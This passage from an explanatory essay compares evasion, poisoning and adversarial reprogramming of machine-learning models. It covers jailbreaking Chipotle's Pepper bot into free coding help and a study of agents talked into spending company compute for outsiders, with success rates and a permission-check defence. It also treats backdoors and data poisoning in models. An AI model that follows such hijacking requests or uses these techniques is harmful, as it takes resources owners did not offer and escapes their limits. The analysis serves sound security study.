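3. Look up the label. If the classifier answers "white shark", the count is three.

Over 100,000 test pictures, the answer was right 99.9% of the time.

The counting task is easier than it sounds. Sixteen positions allow only 58,650 different pictures with one to ten squares, and the search for the program used about 20 million randomly drawn pictures, so it had already included nearly every test picture. Each square also changes the total brightness by the same amount, so a network could get the count right without recognising a square. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism well, but it could not rule out memorisation.

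### Digits, small photographs and scrambled pixels

Elsayed and colleagues next reprogrammed six ImageNet networks to classify the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and tested them on separate images. Each task again had ten labels, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly. The last column is for networks with random weights, discussed below.

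| Network | Counting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Scrambled MNIST | MNIST, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.9 | 97.5 | 69.1 | 97.1 | 45.4 |
| Inception V4 | 99.99 | 96.5 | 66.8 | 97.2 | 18.6 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.9 | 97.4 | 67.2 | 96.8 | 11.4 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 62.1 | 96.9 | 10.3 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 63.0 | 96.8 | 17.6 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.7 | 95.0 | 58.6 | 97.2 | 93.3 |

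On digits, Inception V3 did almost as well on test images as on the practice images, where it scored 97.8%, so the program had not just memorised its examples. CIFAR-10 was harder, and the best result, 69.1%, is far below the 95.2% scored by the normally trained CIFAR-10 network described earlier. Elsayed and colleagues could not tell whether a frame of fixed pixels is too weak for the task or their search had missed a better frame.

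Reprogramming does not require the new task to resemble the old one. Digits and photographs may share features such as edges and strokes, which the network has already learned and the program could exploit. To test whether this explains the results, the researchers scrambled the pixels of the digits, which destroys every stroke. Inception V3 still classified 97.1% of them correctly, and four of the six networks did better on scrambled digits than on intact ones.

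Adversarial training made no practical difference. An Inception V3 trained that way also reached 97.5% on digits. It had learned to keep its answers steady under small changes to photographs, but the program was a large change and the digits were not photographs. Elsayed and colleagues did not test a faint program on this network, and adversarial training might be more effective against one.

They also tried faint programs on the ordinary Inception V3. In one version, they made the program weak enough to be nearly invisible. In another, they scrambled a digit, faded it together with its program, and added both to an ordinary photograph, so that a person would see only the photograph. Both versions worked, but with lower accuracy.

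### Why a linear model resists

Evasion works well on linear models, but reprogramming mostly fails on them. Elsayed and colleagues show why by splitting the input of a linear model into the attacker's data z and the program θ, and splitting the weights in the same way:

score = v₁·z + v₂·θ

The program adds v₂·θ, which is the same number for every z. This can make one answer more likely for all inputs, but the coefficients applied to the data are still v₁.

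For example, the two-feature spam filter has the score 8x1 − 8x2, where x1 counts prize words and x2 counts meeting words. Suppose someone repurposes the filter by putting data in x1 and a program p in x2. The score becomes 8x1 − 8p, so the filter blocks a message if x1 is greater than p. With p = 5, it blocks messages with more than five prize words. Changing p only moves this threshold. No value of p will make the filter block messages with few prize words and deliver those with many, because each prize word always adds 8 to the score.

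The label map gives the attacker a few more options. Reading "blocked" as "no" reverses the answer. A linear classifier with 1,000 outputs would also have 1,000 sets of coefficients, and the attacker could choose labels whose coefficients happened to suit the new task, although the program could not change any of the coefficients.

A neural network escapes this limit through its nonlinear units. The most common kind computes ReLU(u), which equals u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. Take two such units, with data x and a program p that are each 0 or 1:

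ReLU(x − p) + ReLU(p − x)

If p = 0, the second term is always 0 and the first equals x, so the network returns x. If p = 1, the first term is always 0 and the second equals 1 − x, so the network returns the opposite of x. The weights are the same in both cases, but p determines which unit can respond, and the two units respond to x in opposite directions.

Reprogramming relies on nonlinearity, but it can be compatible with the account of Goodfellow and colleagues, who attribute adversarial examples to networks being too close to linear. Their account concerns small changes around one image. A frame that covers nearly 99% of the input moves it far from any photograph, where the network's slopes can be quite different. The nearly invisible programs are harder to reconcile with this account, though their lower accuracy may be due to how little nonlinearity a faint program can exploit.

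### Whether the network has to be trained first

Elsayed and colleagues attacked six networks with random weights, with results shown in the last column of the table. Five scored between 10.3% and 45.4% on digits, while ResNet V2 50 scored 93.3%. The researchers concluded that a network's original task matters for reprogramming.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the scrambled digits, because if the new task need not resemble the old one, it isn't clear how having learned the old one helps the network. Elsayed and colleagues offered another possible explanation, that random weights may be badly scaled, while training leaves them better conditioned. Later experimenters also got poor results from untrained networks, and Englert and Lazić quote one group, Zheng and colleagues, as writing that reprogramming "usually fails" on them.

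Englert and Lazić tested the more mundane explanation. The networks they used contain batch normalisation layers, which record the mean and variance of the signals that reach them during training and use these to rescale later signals. In a new network, the software sets the mean to 0 and the variance to 1 by default, so the layers have no effect. The researchers passed a single batch of 50 images of random noise through each network so that the layers could record new values, then froze everything, with the weights still random.

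With that one change to the networks, reprogramming for MNIST reached 91.8% on EfficientNet-B0, 91.1% on ResNet-50, 90.9% on ResNet-101V2, 90.2% on Inception-v3, 88.8% on ResNet-50V2 and 72.0% on ResNet-152V2. Each figure is the average of five random networks. Finding one program took 30 to 90 minutes on a desktop computer with two graphics cards.

The comparison with the earlier figures is not exact, because Englert and Lazić also combined the digit and the program differently. They stretched the digit to the full size of the input and blended the two, with the digit contributing 4.6% of the mix. This generally worked better than a frame, so some of the improvement may come from the blending. They also tried many blends and reported a good one. Still, a rise from 45% to 90% is hard to dismiss on an Inception V3 network that has learned nothing about photographs. Training evidently helps,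 since the trained version reached 97.5%, but a task as easy as MNIST doesn't require it.

Englert and Lazić also proved that random networks can be reprogrammed, in a simplified setting. Their network has one hidden layer:

N(x) = Σ aj ReLU(wj·x)

The new task has two classes, which sit at opposite corners of a cube with one dimension per network input. Each example is its class's corner with many coordinates flipped at random. This roughly imitates MNIST, in which most pixels are nearly black or white.

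For any such task, some hidden units push the output towards the right class when active, and the rest push it towards the wrong one. The attacker chooses a program p for which wj·p is zero at every helpful unit and a large negative number at every unhelpful one. The ReLU then holds most of the unhelpful units at zero, so the helpful units classify the data. Finding p means solving one equation per hidden unit, which is possible when there are no more hidden units than inputs. The expected accuracy can be made arbitrarily close to 100% in a large enough network, provided the data are too weak to switch the unhelpful units back on.

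A second theorem runs the other way. It concerns the same kind of network after endless training on a very tidy dataset, in which any two examples of the same class point in broadly the same direction and examples of different classes never do. Englert and Lazić prove that every hidden unit ends up as a copy of one of two directions, v₊ and v₋, or drops out. Apart from an overall scale, the network then computes

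ReLU(v₊·x) − ReLU(v₋·x)

This can be positive only if v₊·x is greater than v₋·x, and negative only if it is smaller. The network's output therefore follows the sign of a single linear score, and a program can only move the threshold, as in the spam filter. On tasks that run against the trained direction, accuracy falls to chance whichever program the attacker picks.

This result assumes that the attacker fixed the label map in advance. An attacker who saw the task before choosing the map could reverse it, and the theorem would no longer apply. The theorem also describes an extreme that the ImageNet networks had clearly not reached, since they were easy to reprogram. Englert and Lazić leave it to future experiments to find out whether long training has this effect in practice.

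Nobody yet has a good way to predict which networks an attacker can reprogram. Zheng and colleagues proposed measuring how closely the gradients for different inputs agree in direction. They reasoned that a single program has to work for all the inputs. Englert and Lazić reported that agreement measured before the attack did not correlate significantly with the attack's success.

### Text, molecules and other kinds of data

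Elsayed and colleagues worked only with images, but took the scrambled digits as a sign that reprogramming would also work between unrelated kinds of data. Later work confirmed this, and Englert and Lazić list examples involving medical images, the toxicity of molecules and time series. In some of this work, researchers used networks trained on ImageNet to classify DNA sequences and to identify the sentiment or topic of sentences. The input transformation must then turn each sequence into an image, for example by giving each letter or word its own patch of colour.

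Reprogramming a text model raises a different difficulty, because an attacker can add 0.3 to the brightness of a pixel but not to a word. Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, a survey of ways to reuse fixed models, explain that researchers usually work around this by changing the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model first converts its text. They insert extra vectors there and adjust them by gradient descent. The weights stay fixed, but the method needs access to the inside of the model, so someone who can only type into a chat window can't use it.

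Label maps have changed too. The original choice of the first ten ImageNet labels was arbitrary. A later method runs the model on examples from the new task and maps each new class to the original label the model outputs most often for it. Other methods learn a matrix that combines all the original outputs. This matrix is itself a small classifier, so part of any success is due to it rather than to the fixed model.

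In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues also speculated about recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and can keep information in memory. An attacker who found inputs that made such a network add one to a counter, subtract one, and move its attention when the counter reached zero could in theory combine those inputs to perform any computation. People rarely need to search for special inputs to give current language models a new task, because they can ask for it in plain English.

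### An attack or a way of adapting models

Most later research uses reprogramming to reuse large models efficiently, not to attack them. Retraining can mean adjusting billions of weights, whereas the number of values in a program depends mainly on the size of the new task's inputs and outputs. Ye and colleagues reframe the sensitivity to inputs that makes evasion possible as something that also makes a fixed model adaptable.

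Their general formula is close to the one from 2018:

f′(z) = O( f( I(z, c) ) )

I is the change to the input, O is the treatment of the output, and c is any context that guides the change, such as instructions or examples. Ye and colleagues fit three techniques into this framework. The first is model reprogramming, described above. The second is prompt tuning, in which an engineer trains a few vectors and places them in front of the embedded text or inside deeper layers. The third is ordinary prompting, in which a person writes the instructions or examples by hand, and O often does nothing because the model's text is already the answer. On this view, a language model given three translated sentences and a fourth to translate has been reprogrammed in the same sense as Inception V3 with its frame.

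Reprogramming resembles prompting in that the weights stay fixed and one addition serves many inputs. But Ye and colleagues define reprogrammability as whether a network can be redirected to tasks outside its original training task, and it is hard to name a text task that is clearly outside the training of a model that follows written instructions. Such a model is trained to handle requests like translation, whereas Inception V3 was not trained to answer "white shark" to a picture of three squares.

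The formula also does not separate an attack from legitimate use. The owner of Inception V3 can legitimately put squares in a frame and read off the counts, but a stranger who does the same through a service the owner set up for sorting photographs is taking computation that the owner did not offer. The input, weights and answers are identical in both cases, so the difference must be permission. Evasion similarly depends on the owner, whose purpose determines which outputs are wrong.

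As an example of this kind of theft, Elsayed and colleagues imagined an attacker opening spam accounts by making the classifier behind an online photo service solve captchas, the puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups. They also worried that people would use a service for tasks that its provider forbids on ethical grounds. They compared reprogramming with parasitic computing, in which someone exploits network protocols to make other people's machines do calculations. Reprogramming is milder than many software exploits because the attacker gains no access to the computer that runs the model.

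With the methods of 2018, stealing computation through reprogramming would rarely have been worthwhile. A small network trained to read digits does so more accurately than a reprogrammed Inception V3 and needs far less computation, and the attacker would first have to run millions of images through a copy of the larger network to find the program. Stealing computation makes sense when someone else's model can do something that would be too expensive for the attacker to do independently, such as writing software with a language model.

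### The Chipotle support bot

The American restaurant chain Chipotle launched a chatbot called Pepper in 2020 to take orders. In March 2026 people discovered that it also answered programming questions and wrote Python code. CX Foundation's trade article *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) says the bot was nudged off task and calls this a benign example of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore the limits its operator has set. Customers had apparently done the same with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant.

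Two developers then went further, as Wright reported in *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* (2026). Maksim Soltan worked out the protocol that Pepper's chat window used to reach Chipotle's servers, so other software could send requests directly to Pepper. Rob Dezendorf built this into OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, and released the result as ChipotlAI Max. Anyone who installed it could write software with Chipotle paying for the computation.

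The accounts differ on when Chipotle stopped its bot from discussing irrelevant subjects. CX Foundation reported on March 24 that the company had already done so. But Downes (2026), in *ChipotlAI-Max*, quotes the project's page in June as calling the bot "still live", and according to Wright, Chipotle changed its product after ChipotlAI Max appeared. The March fix may have covered only some ways of reaching the bot, or it may have stopped working.

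Some parts of the case easily fit the definition of reprogramming. Nobody outside Chipotle or its suppliers could alter the weights. The developers chose the task and wanted correct code that they did not already have. The label map was trivial because the bot's answer was the code itself.

The adversarial program is harder to identify here, because users in March seem to have done little more than ask. Coding tools normally attach the same standing instructions to every request, and if ChipotlAI Max did so, that text would be the nearest equivalent to the frame around the squares. Nobody needed gradients to find it. Soltan worked out the protocol through ordinary reverse engineering, which gave people a more convenient way to reach the bot without changing what it could do.

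The main doubt is whether the bot acquired a new function. Wright reports that Pepper runs on Amelia, a conversation system from IPsoft. A system built in 2020 to take burrito orders probably could not write Python unaided, so by 2026 it presumably used a general language model. Such a model can write code before anyone attacks it. Inception V3, by contrast, could not report a number until the attackers supplied a frame and a label map.

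Whether the case counts as reprogramming therefore depends on what f stands for. If f is Chipotle's public ordering service, the case counts, because the developers gave the service a new task using inputs alone. If f is the underlying language model, they only bypassed the restrictions around it. The second reading seems more accurate, because the definition concerns what a model's weights compute. A phisher who shows a harmless page to an automated scanner likewise gets past a security system without making its model err.

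Chipotle's terms of use make the owner's purpose explicit by forbidding users to alter its services except as needed for their "intended purpose". Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor whom Wright interviewed, thought this might give Chipotle a claim, but that damages would be hard to quantify because the extra use hardly affected the company's costs. CX Foundation, however, thought Chipotle had risked spending significant sums on tokens. Neither gives a figure for the developers' use. Joseph DeMarco, a lawyer who specialises in cybercrime, compared that use to taking too many free samples at a supermarket.

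NIST's 2025 index of attacks has no class for reprogramming, so a security team would have trouble deciding where to record a case of it.

The same kind of theft becomes more serious when the model can do more than write text. *Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that can use computing hardware, paid services and company accounts. The attacker asks the agent to use these resources for them, for example by training the attacker's own model on the company's hardware, rather than asking for a password or key, which an agent will often refuse to hand over. In 900 test prompts run in simulated environments, these requests succeeded 70.0% of the time on average with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 89.6% with GPT-5.5. Across the four models tested, the success rate for attempts to obtain the resource itself was 62 to 84 percentage points lower.

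Most of these cases are probably not reprogramming either. An agent that trains a stranger's model is correctly doing the same task it does for employees every day. Only the beneficiary has changed, and neither the 2018 formula nor the 2025 one includes a term for the beneficiary.

A defender can still act on the difference by checking who is asking. Zeng and colleagues used a small language model to identify which resource a request would consume, and ordinary code to check the requester's verified identity against a list of permissions. On one agent system, this cut the average success rate of attacks from 84.1% to 23.6%, while the completion rate for legitimate tasks fell from 90.4% to 89.3%. A prompt-based defence left the attack success rate at 57.1% and reduced legitimate task completion to 64.6%. Ian Jacobs, an analyst whom CX Foundation consulted about Chipotle, similarly advised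 enforcing a bot's scope in the product and not only in its prompt.

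## What each attack requires and what it leaves behind

A spammer can get past the two-feature filter immediately by rewriting a message. Poisoning the training set has a longer-lasting effect, but the spammer has to wait for the filter to retrain. If the target is a large neural network, an attacker can also reprogram it. The table compares all three attacks.

| | Evasion | Poisoning | Reprogramming |
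|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must control | one input, or something a sensor picks up | part of the training data, and for most backdoors a later input too | usually most of the input; must also see the output |
| When | after training | before or during training | after training |
| What the attacker must know | at least what the model is for; knowing the weights helps | where the training data comes from | the weights, in the 2018 method, and the right answers to practice examples |
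| Work before the first success | anything from blurring a logo to thousands of queries | writing and placing the poison, then waiting for training | a long search for the program |
| Cost of each further success | usually a new change for each new input | nothing, or adding the trigger | adding the program and sending one query |
| Who bears the harm | the owner, and anyone relying on that output | potentially everyone who uses the model | mainly the owner, who pays for the computation |

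Reprogramming is the only one of the three attacks that requires the attacker to see the model's output. A spammer profits when a filter misses spam, even without seeing the filter's verdict, but someone who reprograms a classifier to count squares has to see the label to get the count. An automatic gate with a camera is therefore vulnerable to evasion, but a reprogramming attacker could get at most a yes or no from it.

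### NIST's six capabilities

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that an attacker on a predictive model might have. Four of them concern training:

- Training data control means inserting or modifying training examples.
- Label limit is really a restriction. An attacker under it can choose the examples but not their labels, as in clean-label poisoning.
- Model control means changing the weights directly. An attacker might plant a trigger in a finished model, or send malicious updates in federated learning, where many participants train one model together.
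- Source code control means altering the learning algorithm's code, including its random number generator or any outside library it relies on.

These capabilities belong to poisoning, though a poisoner doesn't need all of them. The other two concern the finished model. Evasion requires testing data control, the ability to alter the inputs the model receives. Black-box evasion attacks also rely on query access, the ability to submit inputs and receive labels or scores.

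The NIST index has no entry for reprogramming, so the capabilities it requires are open to debate. It clearly needs query access, because the attacker has to read the model's answers. Whether it needs testing data control depends on how that capability is defined. NIST describes it as adding perturbations to testing samples, which suggests an input that already belongs to the owner's task, whereas a reprogramming attacker builds the whole input. If the capability means deciding what the model receives, reprogramming needs more of it than evasion does. Reprogramming needs none of the capabilities that concern training.

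The six capabilities cover what an attacker can change or submit. Vassilev and colleagues deal separately with what the attacker knows. That knowledge matters for reprogramming because Elsayed and colleagues assumed an attacker who could read the network's weights. Such an attacker could also run a private copy of the model, so reprogramming someone else's copy would save only the cost of running it.

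According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and testing data, because the attacker must put the trigger in both. That was a fair summary in 2025, but the file-path trigger that Hu and colleagues tested in 2026 is an exception. An attacker who picks a trigger that the victim will supply needs to control only the training data.

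### Whether these attacks break access rules

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy from Microsoft and Harvard, lists eleven kinds of deliberate attack and marks whether each one violates the traditional technological notion of access or authorisation, as an ordinary computer break-in does. It marks perturbation (its name for evasion), poisoning and reprogramming "No", and gives almost the same reason for each. The attacker needs no special privileges and sends data to the system just as a legitimate user would.

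In two of the four attacks marked "Yes", a company that supplies machine-learning services abuses its customer's trust, either by recovering private training data or by planting a backdoor. In the other two, an attacker tampers with a model that people download or exploits an ordinary software bug.

An evasion attack usually doesn't require breaking into anything, since anyone may send an email to a filtered mailbox or walk past a camera. An attacker might have to break in somewhere to steal the weights for a white-box attack, but that would be a separate offence committed beforehand.

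Evasion can give an attacker unauthorized access even when the attack itself breaks no access rule, because many of the models that people attack exist to enforce those rules. Someone who fools a face-verification model with a mask breaks no access rule by standing in front of the camera, but may end up inside another person's account. In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) write that evasion is not necessarily an access violation, yet they compare targeted evasion to "remote elevation of privilege", which means gaining rights on a system from a distance.

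A poisoning attack changes a model's training, but whether it breaks an access rule depends on how the poison gets in. The people who poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay needed only Twitter accounts. But Marshall and colleagues describe a company that trains a model on oil futures data from a trusted website. An attacker alters the data through SQL injection, which makes the website's database run the attacker's commands. This is a break-in, but the victim is the website, not the company. Siva Kumar and colleagues also count a backdoor planted by a hired training provider as a violation, though it could leave exactly the same weights as one planted by a stranger who published a web page.

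A reprogramming attacker typically has permission to use the service, but not for that purpose. Access controls usually check who is calling, not why, so they would not have stopped the people who got Chipotle's public support bot to write code. Marshall and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition service whose access controls are so weak that outsiders can build it into harmful apps, such as a deepfake generator. This is probably misuse rather than reprogramming under the 2018 definition, because the service would still be recognising faces. It does show that the "No" applies to services open to the attacker. If the owner had restricted access properly, the same outsiders would have had to break a rule.

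Siva Kumar and colleagues also say that all three attacks compromise integrity, which they define as assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system. Evasion and reprogramming don't modify the system, so by that definition only poisoning should count as an integrity attack. NIST defines an integrity violation as one that makes a system fail at its intended objectives, which includes evasion.

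### Whether evasion is the easiest attack

Evasion is arguably the easiest of the three attacks because any user can submit inputs, the attacker needs no inside knowledge, and the attack works immediately. Poisoning requires privileged access to the training data.

Bitton and colleagues asked eight specialists in security and adversarial machine learning to compare attributes of attacks in pairs, such as which of two kinds of access is harder to get. They combined the answers into a severity score for each type of attack. Some kinds of black-box evasion ranked among the most severe, while poisoning scored relatively low because the attacker must be able to write to the training set. The experts agreed strongly, with a coefficient of 0.75 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

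But this score gave more weight to what an attacker needs than to the damage an attack does, so the ranking mostly reflects how easy each attack is. Two years earlier, Marshall and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning because there were no standard ways to detect it and developers relied on unvetted public data. The two groups had different training sets in mind, one inside a company's own systems and the other collected from outside.

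#### Submitting inputs

Anyone who can use a model can send it an input, but the model may not receive exactly what the attacker calculated. A sticker on a road sign, for example, has to work from different distances and angles, in changing light and through an imperfect camera. Attackers can allow for some of this variation by optimising the perturbation over many simulated views at once, a technique called expectation over transformation, but this takes more computation. Object detectors are harder to fool than simple classifiers because the attacker has to mislead them in several regions of the picture at different scales.

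Software also limits attackers. Many security models receive only a list of features extracted from a file, and there may be no working program with the list an attacker wants. The experts Bitton and colleagues surveyed thought attacks were far harder on systems that extract features and on systems with A/B testing, in which the owner tries a new model on a small share of live traffic before adopting it. A/B testing probably hinders poisoning more than evasion, because it gives the owner a chance to reject a damaged model, while an evasion attacker can target whichever model is in use.

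Such limits hinder reprogramming more. In the counting experiment, the adversarial program filled nearly 99% of the picture, far more than someone who can only place an object in front of a camera would control. A service that cropped or compressed every upload could also damage the program.

#### Knowing the model

The phishers who cropped and blurred logos apparently succeeded without inside knowledge of the model. The strongest evasion methods use the model's weights, but attackers without access to them can close much of the gap by querying the model. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

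An attacker can also copy the model first. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who recovered a credit-risk model hosted by BigML with 1,150 queries in under ten minutes. Copying a large neural network is much harder, and Vassilev and colleagues describe even a functionally equivalent copy as computationally prohibitive in general. But an evasion attacker can use a rough substitute. Researchers got past an email filter from the security company Proofpoint by training a substitute and applying what they learned from it to the real system.

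A poisoner may need to know even less about the weights, since training has not set them yet. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents worked on models of four sizes without having to be tailored to any of them. A poisoner mainly has to know where developers collect their data. Evasion therefore has an advantage over reprogramming in needing no inside knowledge, but hardly any over poisoning.

#### Reaching the training data

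Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning attacks are difficult to carry out in practice because the attacker needs control over the training process. They also say that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used to train models. Both can be true because developers get their data from very different places.

Siva Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers poisoned a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Poisoning 8% of the data changed the recommended dose by 75% for half of the patients. To do this in practice, an attacker would have to get false records into a medical dataset. Poisoning a language model trained on web pages is easier because the attacker can publish the poisoned text online.

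Publishing poisoned data does not guarantee that it will reach the training set, and most of the comments in Graf and colleagues' simulation never reached it. The attacker also can't be sure when a developer will next collect data, or which models will be trained on it. An evasion attacker who can see the model's answer knows immediately whether the attack worked.

#### When the costs fall

Evasion succeeds as soon as the model gives a wrong answer, but the attacker usually has to start again with the next input. In the spam filter, evasion takes three added words per message, while poisoning takes ten messages of six prize words each, or 60 words. Counting only words, poisoning takes less effort once the attacker sends more than 20 messages like (3, 1).

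A spammer has to repeat this work for each new message, but can send one rewritten message to a million people, at least until the filter's owner notices and blocks it. Some image attacks avoid the repeated work by finding one perturbation that works on most inputs. This takes a longer search beforehand, which makes the effort they require more like that of reprogramming.

The search for an adversarial program can be very long. Elsayed and colleagues used four to eight graphics processors for each one. Their programs for counting squares and reading digits took 60,000 to 100,000 steps, and those for CIFAR-10 took 300,000. Every step processes a batch of pictures, which for Inception V3 on CIFAR-10 meant 50 on each of six processors. The whole search therefore ran 90 million pictures forwards and backwards through the network:

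50 × 6 × 300,000 = 90,000,000

A 20-step PGD attack on one image takes 20 forward and backward passes, so the same computation would be enough to attack 4.5 million images. But once the program exists, each use takes only one query and a trivial amount of arithmetic. Finding a program can also take less computation than the 2018 figures, since Englert and Lazić later used a desktop computer to find programs for reading digits.

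Without the weights, a reprogramming attacker cannot backpropagate and has to estimate the gradient from queries, as in black-box evasion. Elsayed and colleagues did not test this. The simplest estimate compares the model's scores for a picture before and after a small random change to the program, which takes two queries. The counting program for Inception V3 took 20 million pictures to find, so the same search would need roughly 40 million queries. If the service charged a tenth of a cent per query, the search would cost about $40,000.

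A more frugal attacker could use 1,000 practice pictures 20 times each, which would take 40,000 queries and cost $40 at the same price. But these gradient estimates are noisy, so a short search might produce a poor program, and the result would depend heavily on the task. If the service ran a publicly available model, the attacker could avoid the queries by searching on a private copy.

Evasion is therefore the easiest way to get one wrong answer from a model that is already running. An attacker who wants wrong answers for months, or from models that developers have not built yet, may find poisoning easier if the training data comes from the public. Reprogramming an image classifier is rarely the easy option. A language model can be made to do a new task just by asking, but it is doubtful whether that counts as reprogramming.

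### What a checksum can detect

A checksum, or hash, is a short string computed from a file. Changing even one weight almost certainly changes the string, so an owner can use a checksum to detect tampering with a stored model.

Checking a model's weights for changes does not reveal evasion or reprogramming, because neither attack changes them. For the same reason, reloading the original weights does not stop either attack. The restored model will give the same wrong answer to the same adversarial example, and the same adversarial program will still work on it.

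A checksum often fails to reveal poisoning too. If the poison was in the training data, the weights were already bad when the owner first computed the checksum, so later checksums will match the original. A checksum detects changes to a finished model, such as when someone swaps the file on a download site. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite a check of models shared for Caffe, a software library for neural networks. One model's hash did not match the published one, which suggested tampering, and 22 models had no hash at all.

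### Traces and remedies

An evasion attacker who searches by querying the model has to send many similar inputs. Marshall and colleagues recommend enforcing a minimum time between queries to slow the search, and raising an alert when several classifiers disagree sharply about inputs from one user or a small group. They also warn that an attacker who probes offline may leave no recognisable traffic, because the target receives only the finished input.

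The altered input in an evasion attack is hard to detect. One detection method, feature squeezing, runs the model on both the input and a simplified version, such as an image with fewer colours, and treats a large difference between the answers as a sign of attack. But an attacker who knows about a detector can try to fool it along with the model. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that later work found detection as hard as building a robust model.

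Reprogramming should be easier to spot, at least in its 2018 form. Every input contains the same program, and the answers come from only ten of the 1,000 labels. Even when Elsayed and colleagues hid the digits and the program inside an ordinary photograph, they used the same photograph each time. An owner who compared one account's uploads would find thousands of nearly identical pictures. An attacker could vary the photographs and use more labels, but would then have more trouble finding a program that works.

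Marshall and colleagues treat reprogramming as abuse and expect a company to disable the offender's account rather than open a security incident. Disabling the account is quick and stops one customer, but the program will still work for anyone else who has a copy. Retraining the model could break the program, because the attacker fitted it to the old weights, but the attacker could then search for another.

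Closing an account is less useful against evasion, since a spammer doesn't need an account with the filter's owner. The owner has to change the model or the system around it, for example through adversarial training or a second check. Restoring the model to its state before the attack doesn't help, because it already had the weakness then.

After a poisoning attack, developers may be able to restore a safe version of the model. Marshall and colleagues advise them to quarantine the bad data and retrain, or to roll back to an earlier model. If the spam filter's owner deletes the ten poisoned messages at (6, 0) and retrains, the legitimate mean returns to (0, 4) and the filter blocks (3, 1) again. Retraining without deleting those messages would reproduce the poisoned filter.

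The hard part is detecting the poisoning and finding the examples that caused it, especially if the attack was a backdoor. *Poison forensics*, which Vassilev and colleagues describe, traces an attack noticed in the deployed model back to the training examples responsible. It works only if the developer kept the training data, and it can begin only after the backdoor has been triggered.

Retraining a spam filter takes seconds, but repeating the pretraining of a large language model can be very expensive, so developers have reason to repair the poisoned weights instead. They can prune the network (remove some of its units) or fine-tune it on clean data. For image classifiers, they can also search for the pattern that most reliably causes a particular wrong answer, which is probably the trigger.

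None of these repairs is dependable. According to Vassilev and colleagues, most defences of this kind were designed for image classifiers with a fixed trigger. A more general method trains a second model to recognise backdoored models, but it needs thousands of models as examples. They also cite a theoretical result that a defender cannot distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without further assumptions about the attack. Fine-tuning on clean data can even help the attacker, as it did with Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor.

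### How the EU AI Act names these attacks

European law distinguishes some of these attacks by name. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces, covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. Its fifth paragraph requires them to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Providers must, where appropriate, take measures against:

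- data poisoning, which the Act describes as manipulating the training data
- model poisoning, or manipulating pre-trained components used in training
- "adversarial examples or model evasion", meaning inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks and model flaws

The description of evasion requires intent but doesn't limit the size of the change, much like OpenAI's 2017 definition. "Model poisoning" has a narrower meaning than in NIST's usage, which also covers direct changes to a finished model's weights.

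The Act covers accidents separately in paragraph 4, which requires resilience against errors and faults, including those that arise from a system's surroundings. A stop sign obscured by snow would fall under paragraph 4, while one that an attacker had painted white would fall under paragraph 5.

Article 15 does not name reprogramming. Its phrase about making the model err fits poorly, because a reprogramming attacker wants correct answers to a different task. The general duty fits better, because getting a photograph classifier to count squares clearly alters its use. The wording leaves it unclear whether a paying customer who does this is an unauthorised third party, since the customer has permission to send pictures but not to use the service for something else.

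Legal scholarship on the Act has a similar gap. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) sorts the causes of unintended outputs by whether they affect the model, its input data or its training data. This separates poisoning from evasion but groups reprogramming with evasion, because both act through the input.

Article 15 does not yet apply. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amendment that postponed them. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mentions delays in preparing technical standards. The Council's announcement, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) carries as *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

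## Attacks that fit more than one class

Article 15 lists data poisoning and adversarial examples separately, but a backdoor attack involves both a corrupted training set and a crafted input. An attack can also fit both classes because some systems learn from the inputs they receive. One email can be an attack on the current filter and training data for the next one.

### Backdoor triggers

Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example as a modified input that "induces misclassification or misbehavior" in a deployed model. An image with a backdoor trigger meets this definition because it makes the model give a wrong answer without changing the weights.

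In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the formulas for an ordinary adversarial example and a backdoor attack differ only in the weights. Let w₀ be the weights of an honestly trained model, w₁ the weights after an attacker has altered them, x′ the crafted input, and t the wrong answer the attacker wants. Someone using an ordinary adversarial example tries to minimise ℓ(f(x′; w₀), t), while a backdoor attacker tries to minimise ℓ(f(x′; w₁), t).

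This suggests testing the same input on a copy of the model trained without the poison. For example, suppose the spam filter has a third feature that counts a code word. The clean training data doesn't contain the code word, so the feature has no effect in the clean copy, and the spam message (3, 1) scores 16 however many code words the spammer adds. The poisoned filter gives the same message with six code words a score of −4 and delivers it. The trigger works only because of the altered weights, so the attack is poisoning. If the spammer had added three meeting words instead, both filters would have delivered the message.

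The test does not always give a clear answer. In the TrojNN attack, the attacker derives a trigger from a trained network's weights, then retrains the network with that trigger. The trigger may already have had some effect on the network before retraining. The owner of a suspect model also rarely has an unpoisoned copy to compare it with.

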